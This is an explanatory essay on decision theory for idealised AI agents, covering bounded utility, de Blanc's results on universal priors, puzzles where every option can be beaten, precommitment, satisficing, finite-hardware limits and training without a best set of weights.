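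If there are also ever-worse outcomes, Christiano showed that the agent must violate the still weaker principle that a mixture of lotteries that are all better than some outcome should not be worse than that outcome. A reader's comment on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* compares this to the sum −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − 5 + 6 …. Grouping the terms in pairs from the start gives 1 + 1 + 1 …, but if the −1 is set aside first, each remaining pair gives −1. The commenter draws the opposite conclusion from the one Christiano prefers, because mathematicians accept that some series do not converge rather than declaring that there is a largest integer.

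These arguments support a weaker requirement than a bounded utility function. Russell and Isaacs show that their principle rules out any infinite sequence of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the last, measured from a fixed baseline. The principle allows one outcome to be infinitely better than another. Their example is Maggie, who always prefers a greater chance of visiting the aquarium and considers her chance of visiting the park only to break ties. Her preferences satisfy the principle, but no real-valued utility function, bounded or unbounded, represents them. In general, preferences that satisfy the principle correspond to possibly infinite lists of bounded numbers that the agent compares entry by entry.

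An older argument by Robert Aumann also fails to rule out infinite utilities. He argued that if utility were unbounded, then for any probability, however small, there would be a prize so good that an agent would stake a long and happy life on that chance of winning it. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* accepts this as an argument against unbounded utilities, but points out that a theory could give the long and happy life itself infinite utility, in which case no prize would be infinitely preferable to it.

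The case for boundedness as a requirement of rationality is strong but unsettled, because some intuitions count against it. Russell and Isaacs quote McGee, who objected that bounded utility would require people to trade a thousand years of happiness, if it started late enough, for a chocolate bar today. They also discuss Methuselah, who would give up a guaranteed dollar for any chance of a longer life, however small, if the extension were long enough. They find his preferences reasonable, even though those preferences violate their own principle, and they admit that they do not know what to conclude.

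### Universal priors

The same problem can arise when nobody offers the agent a gamble. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, showed that an idealised AI's own beliefs can cause it. The agent sends a number to an unknown environment, which returns a number. The agent gives positive probability to every computable rule that fits its observations, and some computable formula sets a positive lower limit on each of these probabilities. If its utility function is computable and unbounded, the expected utility of every input it has not yet tried is undefined. If the utility function is bounded, expected utility always converges, so for computable utility functions a bound is both necessary and sufficient for these expected utilities to be defined.

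The proof compares how fast probabilities shrink with how fast utilities grow. If all computer programs are put in a numbered list, B(j) is the largest output that any of the first j programs gives for a certain input. B is a relative of the "Busy Beaver" function, and it exceeds every computable function infinitely often. For each program that gives an output, de Blanc constructs a hypothesis that fits the agent's data and has a utility at least as large as that output. The probabilities of these hypotheses shrink no faster than some computable function, while the utilities grow as fast as B. Probability times utility is therefore at least 1 in absolute value infinitely often, and a sum with infinitely many terms that large cannot converge.

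*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extended the result to policies for repeated interaction, the setting in which AIXI operates. One prior that meets the paper's assumptions gives the i-th program a weight proportional to 2⁻ⁱ. Under these assumptions, if utility is a computable function of what the agent perceives and has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. If utility also has no lower limit, every expected utility is undefined. This happens even if the agent never meets Omega or a casino, because its prior already includes enough extravagant hypotheses, much as Wei Dai suspected.

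De Blanc lists several ways to avoid the problem. The agent could consider fewer hypotheses. Its utility could depend on the world rather than on its perceptions, although a version of the theorem might still apply. Its utility could also be uncomputable. For example, if the utility of a sequence of perceptions were the length of the shortest program that produces it, utility would be unbounded but every expected utility would be finite. Only the first of these options is much help to a designer, because the second might not work and a machine could not calculate the utility function in the third. De Blanc calls the remaining option, a bounded utility function, perhaps the simplest.

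### Ways to keep unbounded utility

An agent can keep an unbounded utility function if the gambles it considers are restricted. *Unbounded Utility* (Goodsell, 2023) attributes a version of this approach to von Neumann and Morgenstern, in which there is no limit on the utility of outcomes but each gamble's payoffs are bounded. A looser version requires only that every gamble have finite expected utility. A comment on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* gives an example in which each planet in the universe is worth 1 unit of utility and the probability of exactly n planets is 1/2ⁿ. Utility is unbounded here because there could be any number of planets, but expected utility is 2.

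This approach restricts what the agent may believe. If the agent gives even a one-in-a-billion chance to a St Petersburg gamble, and nothing equally extreme offsets it, its expected utility is infinite again. The agent must therefore be certain that no such gamble exists, and by de Blanc's theorem it must abandon any prior that gives every computable hypothesis a nonzero probability. The restriction is also hard to confine to single gambles. Christiano's example is a couple deciding how to raise a child. If the child may later face infinitely many different decisions, the parents' one decision has infinitely many possible outcomes.

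Another approach is to rank infinite gambles by a rule other than expected utility. If one ticket always pays exactly 1 more than another, the expected difference between them is 1, even though each has an infinite expectation, so an agent can use the difference to rank them. Goodsell works more systematically, keeping as many orthodox axioms as possible and proving that the resulting theories are consistent. He accepts that they have surprising consequences.

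No such theory can keep the Countable Sure Thing Principle, so agents like Lin may still pay to avoid information. The rule about differences also can't rank some gambles, such as two St Petersburg tickets that depend on different coins, because the expected difference between them is undefined. And a better ranking does not produce a best action, because if adding 1 to Wei Dai's number counts as an improvement, any number he picks can be improved.

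An agent could instead ignore very small probabilities. If it disregards every outcome less likely than one in a million, the St Petersburg gamble is worth 19, because the prizes from toss 20 onward no longer count. But the result depends on how one divides the outcomes. In a lottery with two million equally likely prizes, each prize's probability is below the threshold, so the agent ignores them all and values the lottery at nothing, although it is certain to win something. Mixing two lotteries with a third can also push some outcomes below the threshold and reverse the agent's preference between them, which violates the independence axiom in a finite case.

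Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe a more general choice between recklessness and timidity, which does not depend on expected utility theory. A reckless agent will give up any sure benefit for a tiny chance of a sufficiently large one. An agent is timid if at some point it refuses to accept a slightly lower chance of winning, however much larger the prize. Bounded utility makes an agent timid. If losing has utility 0 and no utility exceeds 1, a 99% chance of a prize with utility 0.99 is worth 0.9801, while a 98% chance of any prize is worth at most 0.98. Timidity is therefore a drawback of bounding utility, though a milder one than having undefined expected utilities.

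### Why a bound does not supply a best action

An agent needs something close to bounded utility to rank every possible gamble by expected utility, including gambles with infinitely many outcomes. Its utility can be unbounded if its gambles have only finitely many outcomes, or if its beliefs make very large payoffs improbable enough. An AI with a universal prior and a computable utility function over its perceptions meets neither condition, so in practice it needs a bound.

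None of this ensures that one action is at least as good as all the others. Suppose a designer changes the utility of naming n in Armstrong's puzzle from n to 1 − 1/n. Utility is now bounded, and Wei Dai's procedure has an expected utility below 1. But naming n + 1 is still better than naming n, so the agent has no best action. Its problem is the same as the waiting game without the option of never stopping. Any other change that preserves the order of the utilities has the same result, because it doesn't change how outcomes that are certain are ranked. The bound does limit the agent's loss, as in the 1 − r puzzle.

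A cap on utility can create a best action, but only if some action reaches the cap. In the waiting game, a cap of 1 changes nothing because every plan is below it. With a cap of 0.9, stopping on day 10 is a best plan, and stopping on any later day is equally good.

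## What should a rational agent do when every option can be beaten?

An agent with no best action can still choose well or badly. The obvious rule, accepting every improvement on offer, leads to the worst result available in the waiting game. Armstrong gives a more extreme example in the same post as his number-naming puzzles. An agent dies, and God offers it a deal: one day in Hell, then two days in Heaven, then Purgatory for ever. Purgatory's utility is exactly midway between Heaven's and Hell's. If the agent accepts, God offers it two more days in Heaven for one more day in Hell, and repeats this offer at the end of each day in Hell until the agent declines.

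Suppose a day in Hell is worth −1, a day in Purgatory 0 and a day in Heaven 1.

| Deals accepted | Days in Hell | Days in Heaven | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| All of them | endless | 0 | falls without limit |

On the tenth evening, the agent has had ten bad days and earned twenty good ones, which it can start to enjoy at once. One more day in Hell would raise its net total from 10 to 11. The same reasoning applies every later evening, so an agent that always accepts stays in Hell forever and never enjoys any of the good days.

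Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, tell the same story about Donald Trump. They say his mistake is judging each offer without considering which later offers he will accept. Accepting a day in Hell is worthwhile if he leaves the next evening, but he gains nothing from it if he never leaves.

### Wine, charity and an apple

Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints a less extreme puzzle of this kind, which the philosopher John Pollock published in 1983. A bottle of EverBetter Wine improves forever, and its owner must decide when to drink it. Whatever day the owner chooses, the wine would be better the day after, but an owner who always waits never tastes it.

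*When to terminate a charitable trust?* (Landesman, 1995) describes a realistic case. When a trust ends, its money will go to fight famine and poverty, and the money grows somewhat faster than the need. Suppose the fund grows by 5% a year and the cost of helping everyone in need grows by 3%. After 100 years, the fund can meet about 6.8 times as large a share of the need as at the start, and after 200 years about 47 times. Any date for ending the trust is therefore worse than some later date, at least until the fund can help everyone. A forum post, *The philanthropist's paradox*, imagines a donor who tells the trust's executors to keep investing until the money will do as much good as possible. If waiting always lets the money do more good, no date satisfies that instruction, and executors who follow it never give anything away. This donor gives future happiness the same weight as present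 happiness, but one who discounted the future heavily enough would have a reason to spend.

In Satan's apple, a puzzle from Arntzenius and colleagues, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many numbered pieces and lets Eve take whichever she likes. If she takes infinitely many, God expels her from the Garden. Her first priority is to stay, and her second is to eat as much apple as possible. Satan tells her to consider one piece at a time. If she takes only finitely many of the other pieces, taking piece 1 gives her more apple at no risk. If she takes infinitely many of the others, she will be expelled anyway, and taking piece 1 still gives her more apple. So she is better off taking piece 1 whichever other pieces she takes. The same is true of every other piece, so she takes them all and is expelled.

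Suppose piece n is 1/2ⁿ of the apple, a whole apple is worth 1, and expulsion is worth −10. Taking the first three pieces is worth 0.875, and taking the first ten is worth about 0.999. Taking every piece is worth 1 − 10 = −9.

### What the puzzles share and where they differ

In each of these puzzles, as in the waiting game, an endless series of better and better plans converges to another available plan that is far worse. Depending on the puzzle, that worse plan is to always accept God's deal, never open the bottle, never end the trust, or take every piece. The 1 − r puzzle has no such plan, so an agent that keeps improving its answer never reaches a bad one, but it never gives an answer either.

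| Puzzle | Utility as the agent continues for longer before stopping | If it never stops | Is each further step better whatever the agent does later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heaven and Hell | Rises without limit | Eternity in Hell | No |
| Ever-better wine | Rises, perhaps towards a limit | An undrunk bottle | No |
| Charitable trust | Rises while the money outgrows the need | No one gets help | No |
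| Satan's apple | Rises towards the value of a whole apple | Expulsion | Yes |
| Waiting game | Rises towards 1 | 0 | No |

The last column matters because it determines whether an agent can escape by predicting its own behaviour. In the waiting game, waiting another day is an improvement only if the agent will stop later. An agent that knew it would never stop would do better to stop today, since stopping on any day after the first is worth more than 0. An agent that waits for ever because it always expects to stop the next day is therefore wrong about its own behaviour every day.

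However, accurate prediction does not settle when the agent should stop. Each day's choice is right, given the later ones, only if the agent is disposed to stop on exactly those days after which it would never stop. No pattern meets this condition. If there is a last stopping day, the agent should also stop on the day after it. If there are infinitely many stopping days, each is followed by another, so the agent should wait on all of them. If there are none, the agent should stop at once.

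In Satan's apple, one pattern does meet the corresponding condition, the disastrous one in which Eve takes every piece. If she knows she will take all the other pieces, she still does better to take this one. Eve can therefore lose the Garden even if she predicts her later choices perfectly, whereas an agent that stays in Hell for ever must have ignored or misjudged its later choices at some point.

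Accidents also have opposite effects in the two cases. Arntzenius and colleagues credit Jamie Dreier with the observation that even a tiny independent chance of taking each later piece is bad for Eve. If that chance is one in ten million, she will take infinitely many pieces with probability 1. In the waiting game, accidents help an agent that always means to wait. If it has a 1% chance each day of stopping by mistake, it will eventually stop with probability 1, and its expected utility is about 0.953. With a 0.1% chance, its expected utility is about 0.993. A smaller chance of error is always better unless it is zero, because an agent that never errs waits forever and gets 0.

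### Trusting a later self to act

The procrastination paradox comes from research on AI systems that reason about future versions of themselves. It again involves the agent whose only goal is to press a button at some point. Each day the agent accepts any choice that it is confident will get the button pressed. It reasons that tomorrow it will have the same goal and the same good judgement, so it can safely leave the job until then. It reasons the same way every day, so it never presses the button.

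This agent fails even though it has a best plan, because its belief that the button will get pressed is unfounded. Its confidence each day depends on its confidence the next day, and it never decides to press the button. It could avoid this problem by pressing the button unless it had a definite reason to delay. This rule fails in the waiting game, where the agent has such a reason every day.

Arntzenius and colleagues discuss a related case. Fred must say "0" or "1" on each of infinitely many occasions, and he wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is indifferent each time. He happens to say "0" every time, and so loses. They argue that whether he was irrational depends on what he could have done at the start. If forming an intention to keep saying "1" would have made him more likely to do so, he was irrational not to form it. If he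 could not form such an intention, none of his decisions was irrational.

### Binding oneself to a plan

The usual answer to these puzzles is that the agent should commit itself in advance. Eve could bind herself to take the first million pieces and no others, and the agent in the waiting game could set a device that stops it on day 1,000. Neither would then make the later choices that lead to disaster.

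An ordinary intention to stop may not be enough. After a million pieces, Eve has the same reason to take one more as she had to take the others. In the waiting game, an agent that planned to stop on day 1,000 can gain about 0.000001 by waiting until day 1,001, so it will abandon its plan if it still accepts every improvement. Dreier's observation shows that Eve's commitment must also be extremely reliable, since even a small independent chance of breaking it at each later piece would ruin her.

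Binding prevents the disaster, but the agent still has to choose a plan. It is in the same position as an agent that chooses a whole plan at the start, and for every good plan there is a better one. As in the number-naming puzzles, how much this matters depends on whether the utilities have an upper limit. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine that God lets someone choose any finite lifespan. If the utility of a longer life rises towards a limit, they suggest the vague rule of choosing a very large number. If each extra year adds the same utility, even a vague rule requires an arbitrary threshold. For example, an agent that binds itself to leave Hell after 1,000 deals gets a utility of 1,000, but it could have had a million or a billion.

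Another question is what would lead an agent to choose one number over another. Arntzenius and colleagues compare this to Buridan's ass, which starves between two equally attractive bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. They point out that a real ass would pick one. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because an arbitrary choice between equal bales loses nothing, whereas an arbitrary stopping day is always worse than some other day. Armstrong's own answer relies on real agents being finite, which limits the plans they can carry out.

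### Whose fault is the disaster?

Some agents cannot bind themselves. Suppose Eve is one of them, and is certain that taking or refusing one piece will not affect her later choices. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that she is then rationally required to take every piece, even though this gets her expelled. To make this easier to accept, they imagine infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece on Eve's behalf. Adviser 37 cares only about Eve and knows that his choice will not affect the others' choices, so he should advise her to take piece 37. Every other adviser should likewise advise her to take the piece assigned to him.

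If adviser 37 thinks the others reason as he does, refusing his piece would be evidence that they will refuse theirs. Under evidential decision theory, where an act's value depends partly on what it indicates about the world, this is a reason to refuse. Arntzenius and colleagues reject that reason because they accept causal decision theory, where only what an act brings about matters. They conclude that Eve suffers because she cannot bind herself, not because her reasoning is at fault. They also deny that a sequence of choices can be irrational when each choice in it is rational. They argue that people make decisions one at a time, so a rule about whole sequences would give nobody a reason to act differently.

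*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham, 2010) disputes this defence, which amounts to claiming that a decision rule is not at fault if it leads to disaster only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Meacham shows that this claim has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory, and suggests rejecting it.

One reason to doubt the defence is that an agent no more able to bind itself than Eve could stay in the Garden by following a cruder rule, such as refusing everything Satan offers. A defender can reply that each refusal, considered alone, is still a mistake, because it loses a piece of apple and causes no other refusal. The two sides disagree about whether to judge single choices or the rule that produces them. Judging the rule makes more sense for someone designing an agent, because the designer settles the agent's whole pattern of behaviour in advance, as Eve would if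 she could decide about all the pieces at once.

### Is perfect rationality possible?

Suppose an agent can bind itself and picks a large number. Some other number would still have been better, and people disagree about whether this makes the agent less than rational.

A 2016 LessWrong post concludes that perfect rationality does not exist in the Number Choosing Game, which closely resembles Armstrong's natural-number puzzle. A perfectly rational agent would be at least as rational as any other, but for any agent that names n, another could name n + 1 and be more rational.

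A reader objected that this follows only if "rational" means "always taking the optimal action", and saw no reason to accept that definition. One choice can be more rational than another even if no choice is most rational. Arntzenius and colleagues take a similar view of the lifespan case, where someone who asks for two years acts better than someone who asks for one. The post's author agreed that choices can be ranked, so their remaining disagreement was mostly about the word "perfect".

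An agent ordinarily deserves criticism for choosing an option when it knew of a better one. If the same standard applied here, every choice would deserve criticism, and the agent would face a rational dilemma, a situation where no choice is rational. Michael Slote discusses such dilemmas in *Beyond Optimizing* (1989). Standard decision theory, which implies that no option is rational, would then be correct, but it would be little help to an agent that has to pick one, because choosing day 1 of the waiting game would count as no more or less irrational than choosing day 1,000.

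A ranking separates those two days, but it does not establish when a choice becomes good enough. It also fits poorly with ordinary judgements about reasoning. An agent that names 1,000,001 does better than one that names 1,000,000, but it would be odd to say that it reasoned better.

### Should rational preferences exclude these cases?

Another view is that the preferences that create these puzzles are irrational. A reader of Armstrong's post compared the Heaven and Hell deal to "supremum-chasing", a problem Alex Mennen had raised. The reader suggested that rationality might require a utility function to satisfy a condition Mennen had mentioned, just as it requires preferences to satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Armstrong replied that an agent can profit from God's offers without meeting the condition. The reader answered that the aim is to maximise utility, not merely to profit.

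An agent with such preferences can lose money through a series of trades that it welcomes, which counts in favour of this view. Suppose an agent in the waiting game plans to stop on day 1. Before the game begins, a trader repeatedly offers to postpone the stopping day by one day, for a fee equal to half the gain. The fees are 1/4, 1/12, 1/24 and so on, and add up to 1/2. Each trade leaves the agent better off. But if the trader completes infinitely many trades by making each one faster than the last, the agent ends up planning never to stop. This plan is worth 0, the same as the original, and the agent has paid 1/2. Losses of this kind usually count against agents with circular preferences, which prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. This agent's preferences are not circular, however, and it loses only because the number of trades is infinite.

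More seriously, no condition on preferences alone can guarantee a best option in every situation. Another reader of Armstrong's post noted that an agent with only finitely many levels of utility avoids the original puzzles, but not a version that uses chance. In that version, the agent names a number n and goes to Hell with probability 1/n, and otherwise to Heaven. If Heaven is worth 1 and Hell 0, naming n has an expected utility of 1 − 1/n, the same as the payoff for stopping on day n of the waiting game. So the agent has no best option, even though its utility function has only two values. It could avoid this only by being indifferent between different small chances of Hell, which would violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Any expected-utility maximiser that prefers one outcome to another can face a choice like this.

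To guarantee a best option, a theorist therefore has to restrict the available choices as well. It is enough to require a compact set of plans and a utility function that never drops at a limit. But the wine's owner could meet this requirement only by having different tastes, such as valuing an undrunk bottle as highly as the best wine it could ever become, or losing interest in further improvement after some date. Wanting better wine and wanting to drink it eventually hardly seems irrational. Arntzenius and colleagues also call bans on infinite sets of options or unbounded utility a "craven line of retreat", and would accept them only as a last resort.

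### Choosing less than the best

The lack of a best option is less troubling if rationality does not always require choosing the best. Slote argues that an agent can rationally choose an option it considers good enough even when it knows that a better one is available. For example, someone who is content after lunch may turn down a snack they would have enjoyed. Choosing this way is a form of satisficing, which AI researchers have also considered as a way to design agents. On Slote's view, the owner of the ever-better wine could rationally drink it once it is good enough, even though waiting would make it better.

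Slote's view is more controversial than these puzzles require. One can hold that an agent must choose the best option when there is one, but may settle for a good option when there isn't. Both views need a standard for what counts as good enough. A wine lover may have one in mind, but an agent that values every extra day in Heaven equally has no natural place to stop.

Pollock, in *Against Optimality*, argues that an agent in a complex world will usually lack a best plan, even when its choices involve no immortality or divine offers. His example is an office robot that has to copy a document and deliver it to either of two offices. Delivering it to office 1 is slightly better than delivering it to office 2. But delivering it to office 2 and then recharging the battery is better than only delivering it to office 1, because it also achieves an unrelated goal. Delivering it to office 1 and then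 recharging is better than that. If the robot can always extend a plan to achieve another worthwhile goal, every plan has a better competitor. Since it must be rational to adopt some plan, Pollock concludes that a plan doesn't have to be the best one for adopting it to be rational.

The robot's difficulty, unlike Eve's, comes from comparing plans of different scope. If every plan covered the rest of the robot's existence, nobody could improve one by adding a further goal, and a best plan might exist. Pollock objects that no real agent could construct such a plan. A robot that distinguishes only 300 yes-or-no features of its surroundings could face 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) situations, and its plan would have to cover all of them.

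He proposes that an agent should instead combine all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out into a "master plan". It should judge a new plan by whether adding it raises the master plan's expected value, and revise the master plan whenever it finds an improvement. This suits the office robot, which can recharge its battery after delivering the document to office 1. In the waiting game, however, the agent also needs a limit on how often it revises the master plan. If it reconsiders every evening, it can always improve the plan by moving its stopping day from tomorrow to the day after, so it will never stop.

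## Can a real machine face this problem?

One could quickly dismiss Sudhir's question on two grounds. The first is that an agent always does something, so its real utility function must have had a maximum at whatever it did. The second is that a real machine has finite resources and therefore finitely many options, one of which must be best.

The first dismissal does not help a designer, who has to write a utility function before there is any behaviour to infer one from. A single choice also does not determine which function to infer. An agent that stops on day 1,000 of the waiting game may have a function that peaks on that day, levels off there, or favours round numbers.

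### The best number a machine can store

The second dismissal is mathematically correct, because a finite set of actions always has a best member. In the discussion of *utility functions without a maximum*, one reader argued that nothing in the real world is infinite, so Sudhir only had to find the resource's limit and the problem would disappear. But the best action under that limit can be strange.

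Most computers can store fractions in a 64-bit format that keeps 53 significant binary digits. The largest number below 1 in this format is 1 − 2⁻⁵³, or about 0.99999999999999989. If the agent in Sudhir's example must choose t from the numbers its computer can store, that number is its one best action. With 32-bit numbers, the best action is 1 − 2⁻²⁴. The best action changes with the hardware, even though the resource and the designer's wishes stay the same.

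The best action is also right next to the worst one, since the next number the computer can represent is t = 1, which is worth nothing. Suppose the agent starts at t = 0.5 and repeatedly replaces t with (t + 1)/2, which is always an improvement in exact arithmetic. After 52 steps it reaches 1 − 2⁻⁵³. On the next step the computer rounds the result up to exactly 1, and the agent gets 0 unless it checks the new value before switching to it.

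The same thing happens in the waiting game. Suppose a machine works out each day's utility exactly and stores the nearest number it can represent. From some day onward, the stored utility is exactly 1, so all those days tie for best. An agent that only compares today with tomorrow stops much sooner, on the first day when the two stored utilities are equal.

| Number format | Best t in Sudhir's example | First day with a stored utility of 1 | First day when tomorrow looks no better |
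|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (bfloat16, common in AI training) | about 0.996 | day 512 | day 19 |
| 32-bit | about 0.99999994 | day 33,554,432 | day 4,141 |
| 64-bit | about 0.99999999999999989 | about day 18 quadrillion | about day 95 million |

Eighteen quadrillion days is about 49 trillion years. Rewriting the goal as minimising 1/n, which is equivalent to maximising 1 − 1/n, would move the best day again, because computers can distinguish much smaller differences near 0 than near 1. So finiteness guarantees a best action, but here that action depends on how an engineer chose to store and calculate the numbers.

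### A machine that can add memory

Finite memory also limits how long a machine can wait. A deterministic machine with n bits of memory and no outside input has 2ⁿ possible states. If it returns to an earlier state, it repeats the same steps forever, so a machine that stops must stop within 2ⁿ steps. At one step a day, 10 bits allow a wait of about 1,024 days, which is worth about 0.9990 in the waiting game. An eleventh bit would double the wait and halve the shortfall from 1.

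Sudhir asked whether the AI could build a bigger computer. The reader who had raised the memory limit conceded, "If it can build more, it will." An agent that can add memory can enlarge its own action set, so a limit based on its original hardware does not hold. The limit has to cover everything the agent can use as memory, including a calendar on the wall or a pile of paper.

How much an agent gains from more memory depends on its goal. In the waiting game, the eleventh bit adds only about 0.0005 utility. If every extra day adds the same utility, as in the deals in Heaven and Hell, each new bit roughly doubles the best total the agent can reach, so the agent has a reason to keep adding memory until it runs out of materials.

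### The Busy Beaver limit

Even with unlimited memory, a program's length limits how long it can wait before stopping. There are only 2ᴺ programs of N bits. When run without input, some halt and the others run forever. The longest running time among those that halt is the Busy Beaver number, BB(N), so no N-bit program can run for longer than this and then stop.

These numbers grow extremely fast. Mathematicians usually study them for Turing machines, a simple model of a computer, and measure a machine's size in internal states instead of bits. With two symbols and four states, the longest run that halts takes 107 steps. With five states it takes 47,176,870, and nobody knows the figure for six.

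No program can calculate BB(N) for every N. If one could, we could write a program that calculates BB(N) and then runs for BB(N) + 1 more steps before halting. Its length would be a fixed number of bits for the calculation plus the bits needed to write down N, about 20 when N is a million. For a large enough N, it would be shorter than N bits, so we could pad it to exactly N. It would then be an N-bit program that halts after more than BB(N) steps, which is impossible.

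A longest-waiting program therefore exists for each N, but an agent has no general method for finding it. One reader suggested to Sudhir that the agent pick a program it believes will halt, but only after a very long time, and spend the resource when it does. Sudhir asked how this differed from choosing an action at random. The reader replied that any number an AI produces has to be computable, so an AI trying to produce the largest possible number is competing to name the largest computable one. To do well, it has to judge which long-running programs will halt. One entry in such a contest considered only programs that can be proved to halt, by a proof of limited length, using standard mathematics and an extra axiom about very large infinite sets. It then used the longest running time among those programs. This avoids guessing which programs halt, provided the axioms are sound.

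In the waiting game, an agent has little to gain from the contest. If it stops on day 1,000, it gets 0.999. If it instead relies on a program that might never halt, it gets at most 1 when the program halts and 0 when it doesn't, so relying on the program is better only if the program is more than 99.9% likely to halt. With unbounded utility, a program less likely to halt can still be worth choosing if it runs for long enough before halting.

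Wei Dai doubted that Busy Beaver numbers were relevant even then. In the comments on *Naturalism versus unbounded (or unmaximisable) utility options*, he asked why an agent should use them to generate large numbers when his coin-tossing strategy already has infinite expected utility. Armstrong wondered how that strategy could exceed the limit on the numbers that always-halting programs can produce. Wei Dai answered that his procedure halts with probability 1 but does not always halt, because the coin could land heads forever. The strategy also needs Omega to supply as much paper as the agent asks for, which a physical machine cannot rely on.

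### Armstrong's finite agent

Armstrong's post argues from these limits that a physical agent never really faces infinitely many options. It begins with an agent that is bound by the laws of nature and has an hour to think about God's offer of Heaven and Hell.

1. What the agent decides in this hour will determine, perhaps with some randomness, everything it does later.
2. In an hour, it can consider only finitely many interim decisions. It might reject every deal, pick a number of days and stick to it, accept today's deal and hope for the best, or think for another hour.
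3. It can estimate the expected utility of each interim decision from what it knows about itself. If it has no self-discipline, for example, it should expect any decision except immediate refusal to keep it in Hell for ever.
4. Finitely many options with known expected utilities always include a best one.

The agent can apply the same method to whole policies. It could count the days and leave when it loses count, leave each day with a fixed probability, or use a fast-growing function to set a very distant date. Since its mind is finite, some policy it can carry out is at least as good as all the others it can carry out.

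This argument is better than the appeal to rounding because it rests on what the agent can expect of itself, but it has a gap. Armstrong says that the hour is only a convenient choice and that an agent deciding second by second would nearly always find "think some more" the best option. An agent that takes that option every second never leaves Hell, just as an agent that always prefers tomorrow never stops in the waiting game. The agent needs to predict correctly whether further thought will ever end in a decision, and a finite list of options does not ensure that it will do so.

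Armstrong acknowledges that the argument doesn't determine what the agent should do. He advises estimating the largest number one can compute and store, and enduring that many days. He also describes the result as an infinity of agents instead of an infinity of options. Each agent has its own maximum, but an agent with more memory or a luckier program can do better. He notes a parallel with AIXI, since for any computable approximation of it, there is a closer one that gets higher expected utility. One commenter objected that appeals to storage and computing power only avoid the real problem.

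The objection has some force for a designer. Before building the agent, the designer can choose its memory, program and stopping rule, and for every design that eventually stops there is another that waits longer. Armstrong's argument shows that the finished agent has a best policy, but the designer still faces the original problem of choosing when it should stop.

### When waiting has a cost

Another reader gave the usual answer from economics. The benefit of consuming more of something normally grows more and more slowly while its cost grows faster, so at some point consuming more isn't worthwhile. In the waiting game, subtracting 0.001 from the utility for each day of waiting is enough to create a best day to stop. Before the deduction, waiting from day 31 to day 32 adds slightly more than 0.001 and waiting another day adds slightly less, so it's best to stop on day 32, for a net utility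 of about 0.938. Day 32 is also best if, instead of the deduction, there is a 0.1% risk each night of losing the resource.

This maximum reflects something the designer cares about, unlike the one in 64-bit arithmetic, and a faster computer would not change it. Where such costs exist, the utility function has a best action and needs no repair. But the original utility function may already include those costs, and the same reader accepted that if utility still rises after all costs, the agent will consume everything it can get.

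The risk of not surviving does not always produce a maximum either. When a participant argued that an agent always has some chance of not surviving to a later time, Sudhir replied with a case where utility grows faster than the probability of survival falls. Suppose the probability of reaching time t is e⁻ᵗ and spending the resource then is worth e²ᵗ. The expected utility of waiting until t is eᵗ, which rises without limit. The agent has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving to t = 10, but the utility of spending the resource then is so large that waiting has an expected utility of about 22,000.

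### Training without a best set of weights

Most AI systems today do not maximise an explicit utility function when they act. Instead, a training algorithm repeatedly adjusts a system's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce a loss, which measures how badly the system does on its training data. Minimising a loss is the same as maximising its negative, so training can lack a best set of weights just as an agent can lack a best action. However, the training algorithm does this optimising, and the trained system need not maximise anything itself.

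The logistic loss, a common loss for classifiers, has this problem. A classifier gives each example a score s, and if the right answer is "yes", the loss is log(1 + e⁻ˢ). The loss is about 0.313 for a score of 1, 0.0067 for 5 and 0.000045 for 10, but no score brings it to 0. Training data are linearly separable if some weighted sum of the inputs is positive for every "yes" example and negative for every "no" example. Once a classifier uses such a sum as its score, doubling the weights doubles every score and lowers the loss, so no set of weights is best, as in the 1 − r puzzle.

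Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) showed in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that when the optimum is missing in this way, gradient descent, the standard training method, makes the weights grow without limit, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. The direction of the weights, which alone decides how the classifier labels an example, converges to the one that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. The loss falls quickly, roughly as 1/t after t steps, but the direction improves only as 1/log t, so further training can still be useful when the loss is already tiny.

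The proof covers linear classifiers and some restricted cases of deeper networks. Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and checked it on validation images, which were kept out of training.

| Passes through the data | Size of weights | Training loss | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
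| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 27.54 | 0.00003 | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The classifier made fewer mistakes as training continued, but its validation loss more than doubled. Larger weights make it more confident about every image, including those it gets wrong, and the loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. The extra training therefore helped if the developer wants correct labels, but did harm if the developer wants trustworthy probabilities. The outcome also depends on the training algorithm, since Adam, another popular one, did not converge to the widest-gap direction on a simple data set.

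Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, make a stronger case for stopping early. They study models with many adjustable weights, trained on data that a logistic model correctly describes. The expected loss on new data approaches the best possible loss if training stops early, but the gap between the two grows to infinity if training continues to convergence. To label new examples accurately, early stopping needs polynomially many training examples, while any method that fits the training data perfectly needs exponentially many.

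Rounding errors sometimes stop training early. If a machine calculates 1 + e⁻ˢ directly in 32-bit arithmetic, the sum rounds to exactly 1 once s passes about 16.6, and the recorded loss becomes 0. In 64-bit arithmetic this happens at about 36.7. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) examines networks that first memorise their training data and only much later learn the general rule. It reports that this kind of rounding could stop training before the networks learned the rule, and that switching the relevant calculation from 32 to 64 bits let training continue.

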